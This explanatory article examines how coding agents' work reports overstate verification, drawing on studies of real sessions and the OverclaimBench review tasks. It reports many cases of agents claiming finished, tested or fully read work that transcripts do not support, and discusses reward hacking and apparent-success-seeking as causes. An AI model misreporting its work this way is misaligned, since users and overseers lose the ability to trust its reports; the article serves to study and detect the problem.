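# Why a model's report that its code is verified can mislead, and how to check it

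## What a model's claim of verification covers

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop to carry out a task. To make a login page reject empty passwords, for example, an agent finds the page's code, changes it, runs the project's tests, reads the output and, if something failed, changes the code again. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, executes the commands and returns their output. Anthropic's Claude Code is one example. The harness also keeps a transcript of every command, output and message in the session, which might include the command that started the tests, followed by the line "12 passed". When the agent stops, it writes a work report, its own account of what it did, checked and achieved, such as "Empty passwords now fail. Verified, all tests pass."

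The harness records the transcript automatically, but the model writes the work report as it writes any other text, so nothing guarantees that the report matches the transcript.

This mattered less when AI coding tools suggested a line or a short block at a time and the developer read each suggestion before accepting it. *Intent Formalization* (2026) says developers have since moved from author to supervisor, and to consumer where they accept code with little or no review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though the median stretch still lasted about 45 seconds. Newcomers let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience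 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than newcomers did, so they were still watching it even though they had stopped approving each step.

Someone returning to a long task starts from the agent's report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observe that this report often becomes the main account of what changed, both for the person and for the next agent, which may resume the work in a fresh session and rely on it. So far, people have caught many of the agents' errors themselves. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions. Fewer than one failure in ten had a visible repair in the logs, and in 91% of those cases, the agent made the repair only after the developer pushed back. They doubt that such constant review will scale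 to longer tasks and background work.

### One request, six stages

Suppose an archive asks an agent to stop its catalogue from accepting impossible dates such as 29 February 2023. The agent plans a function, isLeapYear, that returns true when a year has a 29 February. It writes the code, checks it on a few years, and reports that leap years now work. Then the staff start entering dates. This example has six stages: the request, the plan, the code, the check, the report and the result in use.

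*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains the vocabulary of testing with the same small function, isLeapYear. A specification states what the program must do on every permitted input. The specification for isLeapYear defines a leap year as a year divisible by 4 and, if divisible by 100, also by 400. A test runs the program on a particular input and judges the output. For example, a test might run isLeapYear on 1900 and expect false. The test oracle is whatever determines that false is the right answer, such as the calendar rule, a printed table of leap years or a second program. A test is only as reliable as its oracle. If somebody copies the expected answers from the code's current output, the test will catch later changes but not bugs that are already there.

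Suppose the agent makes an ordinary mistake and writes a leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The function is wrong, but it gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099.

That error occurs between plan and code, but the other steps can fail in their own ways. Between request and plan, the agent can misread what the person wanted. The archive's request didn't specify a calendar. If the archive holds Russian parish registers, 29 February 1900 was a real day, because Russia kept the Julian calendar until 1918, and a plan that follows the modern rule will reject correct records. In a more everyday case from Tang and colleagues, a developer asked for pagination (pages to click through) and the agent built an endlessly scrolling list. In 44% of the misreadings they collected, the request had left out something important.

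An agent can skip a step of its plan or carry it out badly. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of one coding agent, with four models and eight variations of the plan, and found that periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations. An agent can also follow the outline of a plan but fail to achieve its purpose. Yang and colleagues describe a session in which an agent tried to fix missing-table errors by creating the database tables at startup. It added the calls and told the user that the tables would now exist. But the routine they called discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server.

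A check can miss the part of the code that matters. Another agent in the same collection tested a rebuilt plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the program that the plugin belongs to. Initialization took 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin "should start normally", but it hung on the user's next attempt. New code can also prevent the check from running. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, reports an edit to Django, a Python framework for building websites, that broke a function the test runner needs in order to start. The agent claimed a fix, although neither of the two requested test suites reached its first test. Gao counts such an outcome as unknown, neither pass nor fail.

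An agent can report a better result than its check produced. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran Biome, a tool that looks for errors and bad formatting in code, and kept only the summary of the output: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean." The summary shows that Biome ran, but it can appear alongside error messages, and a later run did find a formatting error.

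The software people use may also differ from the software the agent worked on. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it came from an older version, and the new build had not started. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly distinguishes an agent's report from the actual outcome, using the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its session with "Your flight has been booked". Confirming the booking requires checking the database for a reservation.

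### Four statements behind one word

The word "verified" can obscure much of this. It can stand for at least four claims, and the archive's faulty function shows how much they differ.

1. *The model read the code and judged it right.* Nothing ran. The evidence is the model's opinion of a text, usually one that it has just written.
2. *A command ran without error.* The code compiled, or the program started and exited normally. The faulty isLeapYear manages this easily, since it returns an answer for every year.
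3. *Named tests passed on a named version.* For example, isLeapYear gave the expected answers for 2000, 2023 and 2024 in the version that the agent saved last. Both names matter: without the tests' names nobody can tell which inputs they tried, and without the version nobody can tell whether the code changed afterwards.
4. *The program is right on every permitted input.* The faulty function fails here, on 1900.

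Sometimes a person can show that code is correct for every input by trying them all. If the catalogue accepts only years from 1500 to 2026, a script can try all 527 and compare each answer with a reliable table. Most programs have far too many inputs for that, so the usual method is a proof, in which a program called a verifier, such as Dafny, checks mathematically that the code meets a written specification. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks in classical algorithms, requires the verifier to certify a solution for all possible inputs, whereas ordinary coding benchmarks accept one that passes a finite set of tests.

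Each statement is weaker than the one below it. A program that is right on every input will pass any sound test, and a program must run to pass a test. The ordering is least strict between reading and running, because a careful reader could notice the missing rule about centuries, which a run without errors would never reveal. But the user cannot tell from the word "verified" whether the model read the code carefully, whereas anyone can look up a command's output in the transcript.

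Models tend to report a stronger claim, further down this list, than their checks support. "All clean" was based only on a run having completed, and "Should start normally" on one test of the plugin with a stand-in. Readers can also infer too much. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee agents, and found that one shortcut was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. A developer who does this can conclude that the program works from an agent's accurate report that the tests passed.

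A claim of verification can mislead even when it rests on mathematical proof. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes its solutions in Dafny. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and ran the method on HumanEval, a collection of 164 short programming problems. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the solutions, but 94.7% of those contained no "ensures" clause, the line that declares what must be true of a program's result. Without that line, the verifier still proves useful things, such as that the program terminates, but it proves nothing general about whether the answer is right. Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of summarizing the results as a percentage "verified", not the method itself, whose example prompt never included an "ensures" clause.

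The line can also require too little. If a program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but the clause requires only a result of zero or more, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets the clause, and the verifier will correctly accept it. A proof covers every input, but it shows only that the program meets the written specification. Even with a correct proof that its code follows the modern leap-year rule, the catalogue for the archive with the Russian registers would still reject a real date.

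### Three questions to ask in order

Someone deciding whether to accept the work can ask three questions about the claim. Does the report match the record? Is the check relevant to the requirement? Does the result hold beyond the cases checked? Asking them in this order saves effort, because the relevance of the tests doesn't matter if they never ran, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help if they tested the wrong thing.

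A reader can check a claim such as "all tests pass" by finding the command and its output in the transcript and seeing whether they support it. This is worth doing routinely, because Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 sampled reports. The check covers the report's accuracy, not whether the job is finished, since an agent can accurately describe a job it hasn't finished, or make errors in describing one it has. A confident report is also little help in judging whether the work is finished. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of long coding tasks, 57% of the steps that agents reported complete without naming any shortcoming still failed, compared with 65% of all steps.

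Even when a report matches the transcript, the check it describes may have little to do with what the person asked for. Gao has an unusually clear example. Programs often hold output in a buffer, and a "flush" forces it out at once. Users of Django had found that calling flush on one of its output objects did nothing. The model Qwen3-Coder-30B added a flush to the *write* operation, but calling flush itself still did nothing. The official test writes some text, flushes, writes again, and then checks whether a flush reached the underlying stream at any point. The writes had triggered one, so the patch passed. It also passed the additional official tests that Gao ran, so a report of success would have matched the transcript.

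Gao then traced the flushes and found that none came from the line in the test that calls flush. When he cleared the record after a write and called flush by itself, nothing reached the stream. The patch also caused an error for outputs that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before. A second model, Devstral Small 2, had repaired the flush operation properly. Both repairs passed the official test, so its result couldn't distinguish them.

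Passing tests does not show that code works on inputs nobody tried. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) reports an audit of entries to a programming competition in QR factorization, a standard operation on matrices. The entries had passed all the competition's checks, but the auditors' further tests exposed failures. The auditors concluded that passing a fixed set of tests "makes no statement about the general reliability" of the code. They apply the same limit to their own tests, which found failures but cannot show that no more remain.

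How much the untested inputs matter depends on where the program is used. The isLeapYear function that checks only whether a year is divisible by 4 wrongly treats 1900 and 2100 as leap years. In an archive with records from 1950 onwards, this won't cause an error until 2100, but in one that goes back to 1900, it could cause one in the first week of use.

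## How reports of finished and tested work go wrong

Much of what researchers know about false work reports in everyday use comes from one collection, SWE-chat. Developers with public code repositories agreed to log their sessions with coding agents, and the logs include both the conversation and the agents' commands. Tang and colleagues studied agents' failures in 5,785 of these sessions. They used a language model to label the episodes in which a developer objected that the agent had misdescribed its own work.

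Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of those labels. They kept a case only if the developer had challenged a claim and the agent had conceded the point, which gave them 395 claims to compare with the transcripts. For 56 of these, the transcripts had too little detail to show the state of the work. Two of the researchers independently sorted the other 339 by how each claim differed from the transcript.

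### Larger claims than the work supports

In 235 of the 339 claims (69.3%), the agent overstated what its work had achieved. It misreported something it had observed in 45 claims (13.3%), gave a faulty technical explanation in 42 (12.4%) and credited evidence to the wrong thing in 28 (8.3%). Some claims had more than one kind of fault, so the counts add up to more than 339.

The agent most often overstated how complete its work was. In 110 claims, it said a whole job was done when a required part was missing. For example, one user wanted a page to offer domains in a dropdown list. The agent changed one form, the project still built without errors, and the agent reported "All changes are in place." But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still had plain text boxes.

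In another 71 claims, the code failed under a condition that the agent had promised to cover. For example, one agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to "see all HIGH+CRITICAL findings". But the page's search requests set their own limit of 100, which overrode the new default.

In 56 claims, the agent took a real but partial result as proof that the whole thing worked. Two examples are the missing database tables and the plugin that hung, both described in the previous section. The first agent had added the calls, and the second agent's test had passed. For the plugin, Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could accurately have reported that initialization worked with a mock client and that startup in the real program still needed to be checked. The agent already had those facts, so reporting them would have taken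 no extra work.

An agent can also apply a sound result to the wrong thing. The "deployed and healthy" report is one of 12 claims in which the evidence came from a different version of the work. In a similar case, an agent told its user that a fix was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or proposal to merge a set of changes into a project), but the project had merged that PR over an hour before the agent created the fix. Sometimes the agent confuses two places instead of two versions. One user wanted a card on the screen to display the reason for an error, but the agent edited a similar-looking list on the settings page and reported that the card would now display the reason.

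A simpler error is to misreport an observation. One agent created four new to-do files and wrote that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, but the directory listing showed 10. In 21 of the 45 claims in this group, the agent misstated the result of a check, as when it wrote "All clean" after Biome's filtered output.

Faulty explanations can be harder for a user to catch, because the software may behave the same whether the explanation is right or wrong. In a session about an audio player, a helper agent suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. The final report stated as fact that the component's output "doesn't carry audio data", though nothing in the session had isolated that component as the cause of the silence. A replacement built successfully, but that doesn't explain why the old version made no sound. The next person to work on the problem may therefore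 start from an unconfirmed diagnosis.

### How much of it is invented

Cases where an agent did nothing and made up a test run are a small part of what Yang and colleagues found. The closest match in their classification, a false statement about whether or when an action took place or what it changed, accounts for 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%). Even in these cases, the agent may have done real work. One agent reported that it had added a tooltip in seven places. It had written the tooltip and prepared all the supporting code, but it never added the tooltip to one of the seven buttons.

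Far more often, a false claim accompanies real edits and sometimes tests that really passed. One agent had to bring a pull request up to date. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the project's main repository, while the pull request drew on the contributor's own copy, so the user still saw conflicts. Another agent had to make sure that database tables had the same indexes whether the program created, rebuilt or recovered them. Two tests that compared the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But if a table already had a composite key (a key made of several columns), the code returned before it got to the indexes.

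So in cases like these, a reader who looks only for evidence that the tests ran will find it, but the report's claim doesn't follow from the test results.

The 3.8% may well underestimate invented work, because it includes only claims that developers noticed. A developer is more likely to notice that a server still fails than that a check never ran on code that happens to work. Filtering the records may also have lowered the figure. Tang and colleagues told their model to discard an allegation that an agent hadn't done something if the evidence contained only the agent's messages, because many tools display commands and file changes outside the chat. Such allegations made up 36% of everything the model discarded, and some of them were presumably true.

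### What happens after a challenge

Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases from the report to the last action that dealt with the problem. The median case took three more turns from the user, 19 tool calls (commands, searches or file edits) from the agent and 5.6 minutes of recorded time. The averages are higher, at 4.3 turns, 35 tool calls and 12.7 minutes, because some cases took much longer than the rest, with one in ten taking more than 32 minutes. Recorded time includes only the periods when the model was responding or its commands were running. It excludes the time between the agent's answer and the user's next message, so it is a poor measure of how long the developers spent reading and testing.

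Some of this time went to work that the false report had hidden. In the pull-request case, the agent first tried pushing under another branch name and saw that the pull request hadn't changed. It eventually worked out that it was using the wrong repository, connected to the right one, pushed again and confirmed that the pull request contained the merged changes. Even for the miscounted to-do items, the agent had to correct a project status file that contained the wrong total.

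A language model labelled 40% of 849 user messages from these cases as dissatisfied, against 18% of an equal number of messages from other SWE-chat sessions. When Yang and colleagues left out the messages in which users first raised the problem, the 40% fell to 31%. The comparison can't show how much of the dissatisfaction came from the false report and how much from the fault it concealed, since broken software annoys people even when an agent describes it accurately.

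### Reports that nobody had selected for their faults

A developer had already caught every one of those claims, so they can't show how common false claims are. To measure this, Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one work report from each session that had one, for a total of 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the transcript up to that point, and another checked the judgments. A claim counted as unfaithful if the transcript contradicted it, or if the agent had asserted something identifiable that the transcript didn't establish. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

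Of these reports, 162 contained at least one unfaithful claim, which is the 37% mentioned earlier. Most of them contained more than one (62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more).

This is a low threshold. A report qualifies if the agent claims a fix that doesn't work, but also if it gets a minor number wrong. In one sampled report, the agent miscounted some files, but its comparison of two directories was still usable. However, the researchers couldn't settle every claim and may not have extracted them all, so a report counts as clean if they missed its only false claim. They present the figure as a description of the reports they sampled, not as an estimate for SWE-chat as a whole, partly because they took one report per session, which made a report from a long session less likely to be selected.

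### Files that the agent never opened

Judging whether a transcript supports a claim such as "the fix works" takes skill, and people can disagree about the answer. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines a claim that a program can largely check, namely that the agent has read the files it had to review.

Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, and a go/no-go decision on releasing a payments service. In another, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs, and in the last it turns 519 backlog documents into a plan for a software team's next stretch of work. Each proprietary model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) could hold all the files for any one task. The prompts did not pressure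 the agent to cheat, and they asked it to report how it had scoped its review.

For this measurement, a program collects every line that occurs in only one of a task's files, ignoring differences in capitalization, punctuation and spacing. A file counts as "touched" once one of its unique lines appears in the output of a tool the agent used, whether the agent opened the file, searched it or printed a whole folder. Listing a filename or compiling a file doesn't count, because the model never sees the contents. Reading by a subagent, a second agent that does part of the job for the first, does count.

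This standard is generous, since seeing one line of a proof counts as reading it. In one run, the model GPT-5.6-sol saw at least part of all 240 proofs but only 57% of their lines. It reported that it had read all 240, and Smyth and colleagues did not count this claim against it.

The study tested twelve models. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. There were 1,140 runs in total.

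In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. A careful reviewer may have good reasons to read selectively, so the gap alone doesn't make the report false, but it matters whether the user learns of it. For each incomplete run, a language model received the list of untouched files, the agent's final message and its saved report. It then sorted the runs into those where the agent admitted the gap, those where it left the gap out without claiming a full read, and those where it falsely claimed a full read. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading, and together they made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. In 52.8%, the agent falsely claimed a full read.

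| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a full read | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
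| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

The models differ in how they mislead as well as in how often. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually didn't mention what it hadn't read. Claude Opus 5 always made some statement about its coverage, and that statement was false more often than not. Smyth and colleagues had the judging model assess each incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91% of the runs. Most of its disagreements were over whether a report was silent about the gap or made a false claim, so the combined misleading rate is more reliable than the separate rates for silence and false claims.

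In some runs, the model's report was false or misleading about how much it had read. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240 and reported that it had read all of them in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample", when it had touched only 175. One of the files it skipped contained the defect it failed to report. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but didn't mention that it hadn't opened 85 of them. By contrast, after reading 74 of the proofs line by line, Claude Opus 5 gave the number it had read in each folder and called the unread proofs in the largest folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you."

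Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

### Subagents and missed defects

If one agent becomes less thorough over a long list of files, dividing the list among several might help. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six of the models in another 1,200 runs, half of which required subagents and half of which forbade them. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The increase came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were already above 90%.

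Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage without improving honesty. Users still benefit overall, since the figures imply that misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183 per 600 runs. They fell only because there were fewer gaps to mislead users about. When a gap does remain, the user is even less likely to be told about it.

The tasks also contained defects that the researchers had planted, between one and four in each, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers, or a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full read missed 58.2% of these defects. Agents that had touched every file missed 32.4%. (These are shares of the defects, although Smyth and colleagues at one point describe the difference as the chance that a run misses at least one.)

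The obvious cause of the missed defects is the unread files, not the false claim to have read them. An agent reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the relevant lines had appeared in its tool output, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were harder to spot. But their users knew the review was incomplete and could decide to look further, whereas a user who believes the agent read everything has no reason to.

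A model can also open a file without checking its contents. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off, some runs certified the proof after restating the faulty step in corrected form. In those reports, the model also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one in the file without any. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the model was reconstructing a familiar argument instead of reading the one in the file.

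All of these rates should be read with caution because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out the behaviour. Simpler collections of files didn't do so reliably, so they used larger ones with nested folders and defects whose evidence was spread across several places. They tried out their designs mainly on Claude Opus. There were only five tasks, and results varied strongly between them. The figures come from long and rather tedious reviews, and might be quite different for a two-file bug fix.

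### Complaints over time

Developers' complaints are the best available evidence of whether the problem is growing. In their full set of 20,574 sessions, Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back. Agents had reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58% of these episodes, making this the third most common complaint, after breaking an explicit instruction and misreading what the developer wanted. One developer had asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place and the feature was complete. When the developer tried to use it, the program failed because the database had no column for the new data.

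The share was higher in command-line sessions (26.66%), where people tend to hand over broader tasks, than in code editor sessions (20.36%).

Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints of all kinds became rarer per user message, while inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of those that remained. Because the total shrank, complaints about inaccurate self-reporting may still have become less frequent. Command-line sessions, where the share is higher, also became more common, which could explain part of the increase. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. A cautious reading is that false reports haven't declined as quickly as plain coding mistakes have.

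### From one report in three to one session in fifty

In August 2026, a team that analysed 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own coding work reported a much lower rate, with severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. The team defined overselling broadly, as communication that would leave a reasonable user with a rosier picture than the evidence in the transcript supports. It counted a case as severe only if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live under a false assurance, or if the agent's conduct was flagrant. Honest misreadings of a log didn't count as severe, and neither did anything the transcript alone couldn't prove. After one model flagged a case as severe, a second argued the opposite side and could overturn the verdict.

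In one of the severe cases, a tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a decision for every question and saved them all in a file that other agents would treat as settled. In a case the team did not count as severe, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't get past the login page to see the link.

This is consistent with the 37% that Yang and colleagues found. They counted any unsupported claim in a single report, and most of the cases described above, including the dropdown and the to-do count, would probably not count as severe. The gap between the two rates is somewhat wider than it looks, because a session can contain many reports, each with its own chance of being wrong. Someone deciding whether to accept one piece of work should start from the higher number, because the decision may depend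 on the claim that is false.

The 22.58% from Tang and colleagues is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared directly with either figure. It amounts to roughly 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of their sessions contained one. Their count should be lower than one made by researchers reading the transcripts, because it includes only false claims that developers noticed and objected to in writing. OverclaimBench has the highest rate, with a misleading report in 622 of its 1,140 runs (55%). Smyth and colleagues designed its tasks to provoke misleading reports and also counted failing to mention a gap, whereas Yang and colleagues counted only what an agent asserted.

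Three of these four studies also draw on SWE-chat, so any distortion in it would affect all three. Yang and colleagues took their cases from the labels of Tang and colleagues and their random sample from SWE-chat, and the 1.8% also comes from SWE-chat. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who work in public, and Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses for which Tang and colleagues had a model name. OverclaimBench has its own tasks and models from several companies, so it is good evidence that the problem isn't limited to Claude or to one group of volunteers, but it can't supply a rate for ordinary work. The best available starting point for that rate is 37%, which may be fairly inaccurate for a company with private code and a different model.

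## Why models report success they have not established

An agent that has read 175 of 221 files could say so in one sentence. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why agents instead claim to have read all 221, and more than one may be true. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Smyth and colleagues tested the causes, so for now the best approach is to compare what each explanation predicts with what agents do.

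### Rewards for looking finished

Late in training, AI companies use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a set of tests or another model. If the grader can't detect whether the model did the work, a convincing claim that it did can score as high as doing the work.

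Suppose that in training, an agent has to check 500 catalogue entries for impossible dates. The grader gives 10 points for a finished job, 3 for an honest report of an unfinished one and 0 for a false claim that it catches. These numbers are invented, but they show how the average score depends on the grader:

| What the agent did | What it reported | Grader catches no false claims | Grader catches half | Grader catches 80% |
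|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked all 500 | "Done" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Checked 300 | "Done" | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Checked 300 | "200 entries left to check" | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A model gets a better average score for admitting that a job is unfinished only if the grader catches more than 70% of false claims. If the grader catches half of them, falsely reporting success still scores better on average. Smyth and colleagues add that the incentive to do so grows with longer and more tedious jobs, because they take more effort to finish while claiming to have finished still takes little.

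Raising the reward for honesty to 6 points would help, because the grader would then need to catch only 40% of false claims. But the agent would also have less to gain from checking the last 200 entries. Relatedly, Yang and colleagues warn that a reward for merely avoiding false claims favours reports that leave things out.

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from OpenAI. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) acknowledges that models may learn to lie about completing a task because lying earns a high reward. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI said its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI knows how it trained o3, so its diagnosis deserves weight, although an experiment that changed only the grader would be stronger evidence.

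Other research shows that graders can reward persuasion. Smyth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing people without making it correspondingly more correct. Yang and colleagues describe a model, Qwen-AgentWorld, that learned to predict the output an agent's tools would return. It began adding assurances of success, which raised its predictions' scores from a judging model without making them more accurate. They also cite a test of a grader that was harder to fool, in which stock persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

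*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives the most detailed account of this behaviour in practice. He calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects it comes mainly from poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. In one example, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to make a program interruptible and convert it to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones and couldn't be interrupted. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. The agent's summary called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

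Greenblatt found that agents were most likely to skip the parts of a task that were difficult and whose absence wasn't obvious, which are also the parts a grader would have the most trouble with. His evidence is mostly personal experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on very hard tasks with little supervision. He expects the problem to be much rarer in ordinary programming with a person closely involved.

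### Claims that were always true in training

A model could also learn to make false claims even if its graders never rewarded one. Suppose the training tasks were so easy that the model had always done the work when it wrote "done". Training would then have always rewarded the work and the claim together, without teaching the model which one mattered, so it might have learned only to make the claim. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and Smyth and colleagues offer it as an alternative explanation to faulty grading.

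Under both explanations, users would see accurate reports on small jobs and false ones on long jobs. This fits OverclaimBench, where simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce false claims. Training records could distinguish the explanations, because they would contain highly scored false reports only if the grading was at fault. OpenAI's account of o3 suggests that faulty grading was the cause in that case, but it is weak evidence about models from other companies.

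The remedies also differ. A company with faulty graders needs better ones. If the training tasks were too easy, it needs longer tasks, which a model can fail to finish while claiming that it did, and a grader that can detect those false claims.

### Ordinary mistakes in reasoning

Some false reports may need no special explanation, because agents constantly draw conclusions from partial evidence. Many of those conclusions are sound. In one of the sampled reports, an agent said that `npm install`, a command that installs JavaScript libraries, had created the file `package-lock.json`. The file hadn't existed before, and the command succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

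An agent reasons in much the same way when it adds calls to create database tables and concludes that the tables will exist. It is wrong only because of a detail elsewhere in the code. In another case, an agent added a filter to keep certain sessions out of a list. The tests passed, and the agent reported that the filter worked. But under one condition, an earlier line ended the search before the filter received the data it needed. A person who read only the filter could easily have made the same mistake.

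If this were the full explanation, agents should also sometimes report that good work had failed. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that he almost never saw an agent volunteer doubts about its own work. When agents did report failure, they tended to blame something outside their control, and they often called a task impossible when it probably wasn't. The claims that Yang and colleagues collected also overstate success much more often than they understate it, but developers have less reason to complain about an agent that is too modest.

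Bad reasoning is a better explanation for a false "this fix works" than for a false "I read every file". It's hard to see how the OverclaimBench agents that had read less than a tenth of the material could have concluded that they had reviewed all of it. Smyth and colleagues also found that more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no less misleading than weaker ones when they left a review incomplete, though the comparison covered only three models in each family.

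### Evidence the model can no longer see

A model writes its report from the text in its context window. When a session gets too long for the window, the harness may replace the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out a failed test, the model's report may leave it out too.

Some evidence suggests that models make false reports partly because they lack information about their earlier work. The research group Transluce tested o3 before its release and found 71 cases in which it claimed to have run code on an external laptop. According to SegmentFault's summary of the findings, one possible cause is that o-series models lose their earlier reasoning. A model that has to explain how it reached a previous answer may then have no record to consult and may invent an explanation.

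When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate to subagents, explicit false claims fell from 61% of the incomplete reviews to 50%, while reviews that didn't mention the gap rose from 20% to 44%. One would expect this if the main agent saw only its subagents' summaries and often didn't know what they had skipped. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage that Smyth and colleagues quote, that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

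However, lack of space can't explain the main OverclaimBench results, since even the largest task filled only 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models. A model whose window is nearly full can also falsely report that it has finished while the evidence is still in view. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its window filled up and claimed to have finished. He suspects that running out of space had sometimes made the model fail tasks in training, so training rewarded stopping early. Opus 4.6 also stopped early, but with much more of its window left.

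### Whether training has fixed it

OpenAI tried to correct o3's behaviour by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Rewarding the admission is sensible on these tasks because the model isn't abandoning work it could have done.

OpenAI reported large improvements from o3 to GPT-5. When it removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's.

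Yet on OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the incomplete runs by the three later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. This doesn't show that the training failed. OpenAI's tests involved missing images and impossible coding tasks, where an honest model has to recognize that it can't succeed. On OverclaimBench, the model could have read every file and had to admit that it hadn't. The 93.6% also excludes the complete reviews; when they are included, 68% of the 300 runs were misleading. Smyth and colleagues didn't test o3, so the GPT-5.6 models may still be an improvement on it.

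The figure does show that whatever honesty training the GPT-5.6 models received didn't carry over to long reviews. They differed from the other nine models mostly in how often they failed to mention that a review was incomplete, which happened in 45% of their incomplete runs, against 21% for the others combined. They falsely claimed a full review in 48%, slightly less than the others' 55%. Their training may have discouraged false statements more than it encouraged volunteering bad news, but this is a guess, and the judging model was least consistent at telling false claims from omissions.

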